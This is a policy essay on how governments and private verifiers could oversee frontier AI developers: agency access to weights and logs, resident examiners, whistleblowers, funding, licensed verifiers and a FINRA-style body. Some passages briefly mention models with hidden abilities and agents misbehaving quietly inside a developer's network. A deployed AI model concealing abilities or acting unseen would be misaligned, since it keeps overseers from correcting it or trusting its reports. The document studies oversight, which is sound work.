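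Small fines weaken these duties further. Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual revenue gains $10 million by launching a model on time instead of reporting an incident. Illinois can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation, so counting only the fine, the company profits from not reporting even if it is certain to be caught. The EU can fine it 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or $300 million, so not reporting loses money on average once the chance of being caught exceeds about 3 percent.

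### What an agency needs to reach

A general right to "information" invites arguments about what it includes, so a statute should list the main items.

| The agency can reach | It can then find out |
|---|---|
| The weights, or unlimited private queries | How the model does on tests the developer hasn't chosen or seen |
| A version without safeguards | What a criminal could do after breaking the safeguards |
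| Training records | Whether the developer left out dangerous data, and whether test questions leaked into training |
| Models in internal use, with logs of their activity | What the strongest models do before release |
| A log of every test run, including failures | Whether a reported pass was the best of many attempts |

Private queries are enough for many tests. Testers with access to the weights can also train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, or study what happens inside it. But a second copy of the weights gives thieves a second target, so it is usually safer for officials to work on the developer's machines with logging switched off.

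An agency could check that the log of test runs is complete by comparing it with the developer's records of computing use, which should show signs of any run missing from the log.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that developers file quarterly reports on their internal use of AI. They would report what share of their computing goes to AI research that runs without human direction and how much of the output people check. They would have four business days to report any big change. The proposal would penalize knowingly false statements but never a truthful disclosure in itself, which gives engineers less reason to word everything defensively.

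All of this takes time. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, says M&T Bank gave examiners more than 225,000 pages before some of their reviews and another 100,000 during the visits. The institute wants lighter supervision, so it has reason to pick a bad case. But the regulator's staff have to read those pages too, and a developer with something to hide may send more than they asked for.

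### Inspectors and examiners on site

An inspector on site can watch what people do instead of relying on what somebody chose to write down. The US government began trying out resident inspectors at nuclear plants in 1974 and had 20 by 1978. It expanded the program after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and by 1981 it had inspectors at every operating site, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

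Bank supervision gives some idea of how much an agency gains by working on site. Past ratings, financial accounts and market data explain 70 to 80 percent of the variation in examiners' ratings of US bank holding companies, so examiners could form much of their judgment without visiting the bank. According to the discussion slides in Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), examiners add information the public doesn't have, and they add more when they work on site and close to the bank. Outsiders know far less about a frontier model than investors know about a large bank, so an agency should gain more from working inside an AI developer.

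Inspectors who stay at one plant for years may come to see things as the company does. The NRC discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees (NRC, 2022) and sends them to another site for at least one week a year (NRC, 2026). It also limits how long they can stay at a plant, but in September 2025 it raised that limit from seven years to ten because it was struggling to fill the posts (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2025). The old limit had forced inspectors, who live near their plants, to move house at least every seven years (Hanson, *Comments on SECY-25-0042*, 2025). An NRC paper weighing objectivity against experience had already reported in 1997 that resident inspectors were becoming less experienced and that more of them had left the program in each of the past four years (NRC, 1997).

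There is little evidence that long postings make inspectors lenient. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the FDIC, the US deposit insurer. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports that managers there could oversee the same bank indefinitely, and that several examiners told the auditors that managers had overruled their assessments without adequate support. The Federal Reserve and another bank regulator rotate comparable managers every five years, according to Starling. The examiners' complaints are worrying, but the auditors didn't show that leniency grows with time in the post.

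Rotating examiners can help even if none of them has become lenient. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) found in *Noisy Experts?* that who examines a US bank helps predict its rating, even when the bank's finances are the same. A new examiner may therefore notice problems that the last one habitually let pass. Expecting a successor also seems to encourage honesty. At a large bank in Argentina, loan officers reported bad news about their borrowers more fully when a colleague was about to take over the accounts.

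Inspectors can also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a cavity the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a steel lining less than half an inch thick. The owner later admitted that employees had given the NRC false information about their inspections of the lid, and agreed to pay $28 million. The NRC had full legal authority and resident inspectors at the plant throughout, but these were not enough because nobody insisted on looking at the lid.

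A resident team for frontier AI would be fairly small. Ten examiners at each of five developers would total 50, and ARI would rotate them. They would need free access to meetings, internal messages and ordinary staff, which critics say OpenAI's embedded assessors lack. They would also need colleagues elsewhere to run the tests. The NRC, by contrast, is keeping two residents at each operating plant but reducing visits by specialists from its regional offices. NRC staff expected the changes to cut direct inspection hours by 38 percent.

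### Sources the company doesn't filter

Companies write their own incident reports, so they decide how to describe what happened, and they may miss some incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in November that developers send the required reports but that these don't provide an overall view. She said the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

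Victims, customers and security researchers can fill some of the gaps. California's portal accepts incident reports from the public. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models. These channels work best for harm that outsiders can see. When a model quietly misbehaves inside a developer's own network, there is no outside victim to complain.

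Employees may be the only other source for such cases. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases exposed by someone other than management, employees revealed 17 percent, auditors 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) only 7 percent. Most of the employees lost their jobs or responsibilities as a result. Exposure by employees was much more common in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers.

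Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after reporters exposed it. Illinois now forbids contracts that stop covered employees from disclosing violations of its law. California's law mainly protects employees whose job is to deal with the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem may have to rely on older, more general laws.

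A whistleblower may also be mistaken, or see only a small part of the picture. The agency has to be able to check the story, which is why ARI would let a disclosure trigger an examination. Whistleblowers can tell officials which documents to demand, which is what the aviation regulator most lacked in the Boeing case, but the agency still needs the power to demand them.

### People and computing power

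The UK AI Security Institute has had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, compared with CAISI's $10 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. CAISI's entire budget would cover awards of that size for six people. Ordinary federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, and the British institute has advertised top salaries of about £145,000.

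Public bodies can hire some excellent people, because the work is interesting and some researchers would rather do it for the public. The UK institute recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. But a regulator needs enough such people to cover every major developer and to keep working when several leave at once. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* judges the AI Office's staff and budget inadequate and cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

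Special pay scales would help, though no legislature is likely to match $1.5 million. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggest paying for students' education in return for government service and making evaluation a profession with stable careers. These measures would take years to produce experienced examiners. Borrowing experts from the developers is faster, but the agency would then depend on the developers in another way.

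An agency also needs its own computers if it wants to run a model without the developer watching. Testing takes far less computing than training, but long tasks for AI agents can still be expensive. If one attempt at a task costs $500, then testing a single model on 200 tasks, with ten attempts at each, costs $1 million, a tenth of CAISI's annual budget. The developer could provide the computing for free, but it could then also withdraw it.

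Britain has an advantage here because its institute has priority access to public supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 advanced chips, while Anthropic arranged in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's. The public machines are big enough for serious evaluation but too small to repeat a frontier training run to check the developer's account of it.

### The revolving door

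The pay gap also encourages officials to leave for the companies they regulate, and some may go easy on a future employer. But an official can attract offers by being tough and expert, since companies want to hire people who know what the regulator looks for.

Studies have linked moves from regulator to industry with both lenient and strict regulation. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that these patents seemed to be of lower quality. Ed deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who left for law firms that defend companies had, on average, been tougher in their SEC cases than colleagues who stayed. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that bank regulators moved to the industry more often when enforcement was strict, which suggests that banks were hiring them for their expertise.

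The visibility of the decisions may explain the difference. A patent examiner handles many routine applications alone, and few people check any one lenient decision, while an SEC lawyer builds a reputation in open court. Many decisions about frontier AI would be secret, like the examiner's, but each would be important enough for colleagues to argue over. An official would also have only about five large employers to move to, and so a fairly good idea of whom to please.

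The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which former officials can't work for a company they regulated. A one-year ban could cost a talented engineer who later leaves the agency a million dollars, so some won't join. A narrower rule would keep officials off cases involving a company once they start talking to it about a job, and bar them from lobbying the agency after they leave. This would deter fewer recruits, but it wouldn't cover an official who is only hoping for an offer. Recorded votes and a second reviewer make it harder for that official to do the company a favor.

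### Drug-review fees

Legislators who want a well-funded agency without new taxes often charge the industry fees. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies for reviews since 1992. A full application costs about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026, and companies also pay annual fees for drugs on the market. The fees cover roughly two-thirds of the drug program's cost. A company pays for the review whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the agency earns nothing extra by approving it.

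The industry got deadlines in return for its fees. The FDA aims to decide 90 percent of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them for review, and 90 percent of priority ones within six. The fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its goals with the companies. If Congress let the law lapse, the agency would have to lay off many of its reviewers. The FDA therefore depends on the industry as a whole more than on any one company.

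The FDA's median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, the Government Accountability Office found. Extra staff seem to explain most of the drop. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his co-authors reported in 2003 that reviews became faster as the FDA hired more people, whether fees or taxes paid for the hiring.

The deadlines may have made drug approvals less safe. In a 2008 study, Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new severe warning, compared with drugs approved at other times. The confidence intervals are very wide because withdrawals are rare, and the 95 percent interval for withdrawals runs from 1.3 to 27.8.

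FDA staff replied that their own figures showed no significant difference. In 2012, Carpenter and other co-authors used more data and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before deadlines. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines were cutting short the last stage of discussion. Difficult drugs may take longer to review, but that should also raise the number of problems among drugs approved after the deadline, which were in the comparison group.

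Faster approval also helps patients. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access under the fee system had saved at least 140,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most 56,000. If both findings are right, the deadlines for drugs did more good than harm, even though they caused some bad approvals. Deadlines would be much harder to justify for frontier AI if one bad approval could cause a catastrophe, because the benefits of many quick approvals might not outweigh the harm.

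In Carpenter's studies, the damage comes from the deadlines, not directly from the fees. A legislature could charge developers without promising them anything about speed, though they would certainly ask for such a promise. Illinois will divide its costs among the large developers in proportion. A levy like this is safer than a charge for each review because the agency's income doesn't depend on how many models it handles. But an AI agency funded equally by five developers would lose a fifth of its income if one went bankrupt or moved abroad, whereas the FDA collects from hundreds of companies. Nguyen and her co-authors would accept industry money for shared testing tools but not for writing the safety standards.

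Alternatively, Congress could appropriate the money each year. The agency would not have to negotiate with developers, but legislators would regain influence over it, which a developer with allies on the committee that sets its budget could use. Fee funding doesn't necessarily remove that influence. The NRC recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it licenses, yet Congress still decides how much it may spend. When appropriations lapsed in late 2025, the NRC fell short on its basic inspections and on the measure it uses to keep resident inspectors objective.

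In the United States, an agency with its own income would now answer mainly to the president, so Congress has good reason to keep control of its total spending. Congress could charge developers by a fixed formula and approve the agency's spending several years at a time. A hostile legislature could still cut the budget, but not quietly in the week after an unpopular refusal.

### When only the developer can explain the data

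An agency can have every training record for a new model and still not know how to interpret them. The developer may have invented the training method a few months earlier and designed its own measures of whether it works. Officials would then have to ask the developer's engineers which numbers matter, and even an honest engineer may answer too optimistically out of pride in the method.

The agency can question several engineers separately and penalize false answers. It can also compare developers, because only the regulator would see inside all of their systems, even though each company knows its own best. If four developers treat a certain pattern in training as a warning and the fifth calls it harmless, examiners have a specific disagreement to ask about. Comparison works less well for the leading developer, whose model most needs checking, because its newest method may have no equivalent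 elsewhere.

If Virkkunen is right that companies don't always know what their agents are doing, a legal demand for information will sometimes produce only a truthful "we don't know." The legislature can decide beforehand what follows from that answer. For example, it could limit a model to a small group of users until somebody can explain its behavior, which would give the developer a reason to find out.

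## Private verifiers and industry-funded regulators

Examiners with a legal right of entry would work for a government agency, and since Trump v. Slaughter the president can fire the head of a US agency over an unwelcome decision. Some supporters of independent oversight have therefore started looking for it outside government.

Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, argues that the decision gives private bodies a further advantage, political insulation. They could already pay for scarce technical talent and change their methods without years of rulemaking. A president cannot fire an auditing firm's leaders. Officials would still grant and renew the firm's license, but this would give them only occasional influence, whereas they can direct an agency's staff every day. Outside auditors could also judge whether a secretary's claim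 about a dangerous model was plausible.

Insulation doesn't have to make enforcement more lenient. Wilf-Townsend finds it hard to predict the shape of the AI industry in five or ten years, but thinks a few developers might come to dominate it. Presidents would then be tempted to do those developers favors, and auditors with longer time horizons could make enforcement more reliable. But a private body needs income, and the obvious source is the industry it checks.

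### Licensed verifiers

In April 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. Government would set the objectives, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way of meeting them. The FRONTIER Act applies a version of this idea to the largest developers. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill and describes how its independent verification organizations (IVOs) would work:

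1. The Commerce Department sets the requirements for a license, including technical skill and independence from the developer.
2. Each very large developer hires a licensed verifier of its choice.
3. The verifier examines the developer's operations and records, and judges whether its safety framework, governance and precautions reduce catastrophic risk enough.
4. Every six months, the verifier sends its findings to the developer and the Under Secretary for AI Security at the same time.
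5. The department can take away the license of a verifier that does biased or shoddy work.

A developer counts as very large if it has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on development over three years. One that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion needs only an auditor, who doesn't have to be licensed, to confirm that it follows its own published framework. King points out that a company could spend well over $10 billion before it had anything to sell, and so escape the full assessment.

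Fathom (2026), Freedman's nonprofit, supports the competing methods and revocable licenses but wants the government to be able to intervene earlier to make companies fix problems. As introduced, the bill lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model only when catastrophe is imminent. A model could therefore stay on sale even if a verifier reported twice a year that its developer's precautions were inadequate.

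Freedman wants Congress or an agency to set the risk thresholds and verifiers only to measure, so he doesn't think the verifiers would be using government power. FRONTIER's verifiers would also decide whether a developer has reduced risk enough, which means deciding how much danger is acceptable.

Several states have acted before Congress has. Connecticut has a pilot program in which state-approved verifiers assess AI systems, and Virginia's legislature has passed a verification bill. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for IVOs, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. On November 18 Newsom released recommendations that go further, Random Lengths News reports. Under them, the state would set baseline standards, require independent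 testing throughout training and deployment, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. Hadfield was one of the advisers.

Under FRONTIER, the developer would choose its own verifier. King expects competition to reward good work, since no developer will want a verifier known to be slow, incompetent or expensive. But developers may also avoid strict verifiers.

### Polluting factories in Gujarat

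The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly assigned 233 to new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones.

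Under the new rules, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, so a factory could no longer choose a lenient auditor or replace a strict one. Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, high enough to pay for proper measurements. Independent technicians revisited a random sample of the factories and repeated the readings (a "back-check"). In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the technicians'.

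Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney smoke, when the true share was 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limit. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so better firms alone don't explain the improvement. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly at the heaviest polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

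Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence of causation than the central bank studies. But Duflo and her co-authors changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The auditors' reports also went to a regulator that could close a factory. Honest reports to an office without such powers might not have reduced pollution at all.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to default. By the mid-1970s the main agencies were charging the companies whose bonds they graded, and federal rules relied on grades from SEC-recognized agencies. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of them.

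Poor models and an unexpected national fall in house prices explain part of that failure, so the crisis alone doesn't show that issuers' payments inflated the grades. Better evidence comes from the early 1970s, because Moody's started charging issuers in 1970 while S&P kept charging investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie reported in 2012 that Moody's gave the same bonds higher grades than S&P did until S&P also began charging issuers, and that S&P's grades then rose to match.

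Competition seems to have made credit ratings worse. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as Fitch gained business, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting default. This weakens the case that competition among AI verifiers would raise standards. Investors who lose money on a bad rating find out within a few years, but a verifier's failure to notice a catastrophic risk might never be discovered.

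In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain new securities, much as the experimenters had assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final law required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC didn't adopt it.

### Gujarat's rules with five developers

The small number of frontier developers weakens the incentives that keep a verifier honest. Suppose a verifier has n equally valuable clients and loses any client it criticizes. If it gives a false pass, it keeps the client, but there is a probability q that someone discovers the lie and the verifier loses its license and all its clients. The false pass pays whenever

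q < 1/n

A 5 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter a verifier with 20 clients, but deterring one with two clients takes a 50 percent chance. If several verifiers compete for five developers, most will have only one or two clients, so the competition that Fathom wants would make the threat of losing a license less effective.

The government may also hesitate to revoke a license when few firms can do the work. The collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 left four big accounting firms. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters, prosecutors agreed to drop the case if the firm reformed. Many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of leaving only three big firms.

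Random assignment would remove much of a verifier's temptation to be lenient, because a developer couldn't dismiss a verifier it hadn't chosen. But it would work less well than it did for pollution audits in Gujarat. With five developers, a verifier would soon meet the same ones again and might hope for consulting work or jobs from them. Some of the most skilled candidates, such as METR and Apollo, already have arrangements with developers, and excluding them would leave few to choose from. A new verifier would also need months to understand a developer's systems, whereas any competent technician can measure a factory's smoke emissions.

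A common pool is easier to copy. The law could require every developer to pay into it by a fixed formula, and verifiers could receive a set fee from it. Nguyen and colleagues would also tie companies' money to access for several years at a time, so that companies couldn't quietly withdraw one or the other.

Back-checks, in which a government team reruns a sample of a verifier's tests on the same version of the model, would expose invented or selectively reported results. But nobody can measure the true probability of a catastrophe the way a technician in Gujarat could measure the pollution that the law limited, so a back-check could confirm that a verifier had run its tests honestly without showing that its overall judgment was sound. Paying verifiers for accuracy has the same problem.

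The back-checkers would need skills and computing power close to those of the verifiers, so a government office able to check the verifiers' work could do much of the testing itself. With so few developers, the Institute for Security and Technology's suggestion that government assess the models directly then looks attractive, but the head of that office would again answer to the president.

### A FINRA for AI

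Other proposals would have a private body write the rules as well as check compliance. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit funded by fees from the more than 3,000 American brokerage firms it regulates. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join. The SEC supervises FINRA and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), and Congress has also used SROs to regulate the electricity grid and horse racing.

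In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a self-regulatory organization for frontier AI. The next month, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, asked for a similar body in his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Three days later, Eastland and Cook reported in Bloomberg's *US considers Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for one. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) contains the most detailed design.

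| Version | Board | Money | Federal supervisor | Before a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Independent directors and industry representatives | Industry | Commerce, Treasury or Energy, for example | The developer attests that it followed its own framework |
| Hassabis | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Mostly industry | Not named | A review of up to 30 days, voluntary at first |
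| Bessent's plan | Not reported | Not reported | SEC | Safety vetting |
| Thomas | Independent majority | A levy on computing providers | A rebuilt CAISI | The model passes safety tests, even for internal use |

Google's version is lenient toward developers. Auditors would work from standard sets of documents, such as the summaries companies publish with each model. An auditor who saw only these documents could easily miss a test result that the developer had left out. The developer could respond to the findings before the report was final, and the report would go to the SRO in confidence. Google does expect the audits to cover the models themselves once the SRO has agreed on standards.

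Thomas gives the supervisor more control over the industry. Anyone with a model trained with at least 10^26 operations would have to join. The supervisor would adjust that threshold, because existing members might set it to suit themselves. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would get no vote.

Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, as on FINRA's board, which has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Developers would elect the industry governors instead of each having a seat. A candidate for an independent seat would need votes from a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. The supervisor could veto the choice but wouldn't have to approve it. Terms would be staggered and last more than four years, and only the board could remove a governor.

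The SRO's staff would write the rules and examine developers' work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. If the board avoided a difficult subject, the supervisor could set the board a deadline for writing a rule, and write one itself if the response was inadequate. The SRO would order lighter remedies, such as extra tests, and leave suspensions and large fines mostly to the supervisor. A developer could appeal to the board, then the supervisor, then a federal court.

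Thomas would pay good engineers about $1 million a year, which no federal agency can do. The money would come from a levy, with a minimum and maximum set by statute, on companies that provide computing power. These companies would pass the cost on to all their customers, so the SRO would depend less on any one developer. It would still depend somewhat on Google, which is both a leading developer and one of the largest computing providers.

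An independent majority gives less protection than it appears to. On a board with 12 independent governors and 10 from industry, the industry governors need to persuade only two of the others to win a vote if they vote together. They could also block any independent candidate who seemed likely to be tough. Nguyen and her co-authors report concerns about "composition drift" at FINRA, where public governors' conflicts of interest can pull the board away from public priorities.

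Thomas expects developers to want enforcement against one another, because each rule costs some of them more than others. That seems right for a rule that mostly burdens one company. But all of them would save money under a weak standard, and five companies can agree to keep a standard weak much more easily than FINRA's 3,000 members can.

Industry-funded oversight has worked better among American nuclear operators. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up an institute to inspect and grade one another's plants, because an accident at one would hurt the whole industry. AI developers have a similar shared interest in preventing accidents, but the nuclear operators also had a government regulator that could shut them down.

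### What happened to the plan

The administration hasn't created the self-regulatory organization. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a draft order that officials circulated over the summer. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a September Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, reports that Trump didn't agree to set up the body after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk each told him they were worried about who would run it and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Musk had praised Hassabis's proposal in July, according to Eastland and Cook.

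On September 15, OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026) quotes Aidan Gomez, head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian rival, as saying that a small group of companies shouldn't set the rules for everyone. The article adds that even an industry-created body would need a law, partly to protect it from accusations of running a cartel. Thomas thinks the president could begin without Congress by sponsoring a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which can shield participants from antitrust claims.

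Bessent also sounded less friendly to the big developers by September. "We can't let these large labs have regulatory capture," he told a House committee, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

On September 29, the White House and the industry settled for a voluntary accord. The signers included Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang and Google's Sundar Pichai, AP reports. They promised internal controls, teams to check those controls, outside auditors, and a committee of independent directors to read the audits and see that problems get fixed. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding."

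The chemical industry tried something similar after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, with a safety program called Responsible Care that at first had no outside checks or real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were not reducing their pollution faster than other chemical companies, and may have been reducing it more slowly. The White House accord does include outside auditors, but their reports go to the company's own directors.

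### The need for government approval

A private body can't simply take over the powers of an American agency. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it upheld a scheme in which producers proposed coal prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Under this doctrine, known as private nondelegation, a self-regulatory organization's rules need government approval before they bind anyone.

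Courts still disagree about how much control the government must have over private regulators. A federal appeals court ruled against the horse racing authority in 2022 because the FTC had too little power over the authority's rules. Congress responded by letting the FTC rewrite them, but appeals courts then split over the authority's power to enforce them. In 2024 another appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the case. A self-regulatory organization for AI that ordered a model off the market on its own would invite a similar challenge.

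Verifiers that only write reports raise fewer legal problems. But if a law required a verifier's approval before release, a private firm could block a competitor's or a former client's product, and judges would probably ask whether an official could overrule the firm.

A private regulator can also stop being private if government becomes too involved in it. Google lists the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, among its examples of private regulators. Congress created the board as a nonprofit corporation, but the SEC appoints its members. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the board as part of the government and struck down its members' extra protection from removal. Thomas suggests Congress might name the first independent governors of an AI SRO. If courts decided these governors were federal officers, the president could probably fire them.

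### How politics comes back

Thomas admits that any supervisor will now be under political control. A president who wanted weaker oversight could have the supervisor reject strict new rules, veto tough candidates for the board and refuse to approve the budget. Thomas would limit such interference by requiring the supervisor to give reasons that a court could review, and by setting a minimum levy.

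These limits protect existing rules better than new ones. The supervisor would have to defend the repeal of a rule in court, but the SRO couldn't put a new rule into force without the supervisor's approval. Old rules may be good enough for stock brokers for years, but a president could greatly weaken oversight of frontier AI just by leaving last year's tests in place.

Licensed verifiers face a similar threat, because a Commerce Secretary who can revoke licenses has influence over all of them. But a verifier could challenge a revocation in court, which gives it more protection than an agency head who serves at will. Neither kind of private body could have stopped the June directive, which was based on export controls. Wilf-Townsend accepts that national security reviews will stay with the executive branch, but hopes routine testing by independent experts would reduce the opportunities for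 abuse.

Private status would therefore help most when politicians and developers want different things. If a secretary wanted to punish one company, a verifier with a long contract or a board the president couldn't fire would make that harder. But if the president and the developers all wanted a quick release, a private body would have a financial reason to be lenient, and its supervisor would have no reason to correct it.
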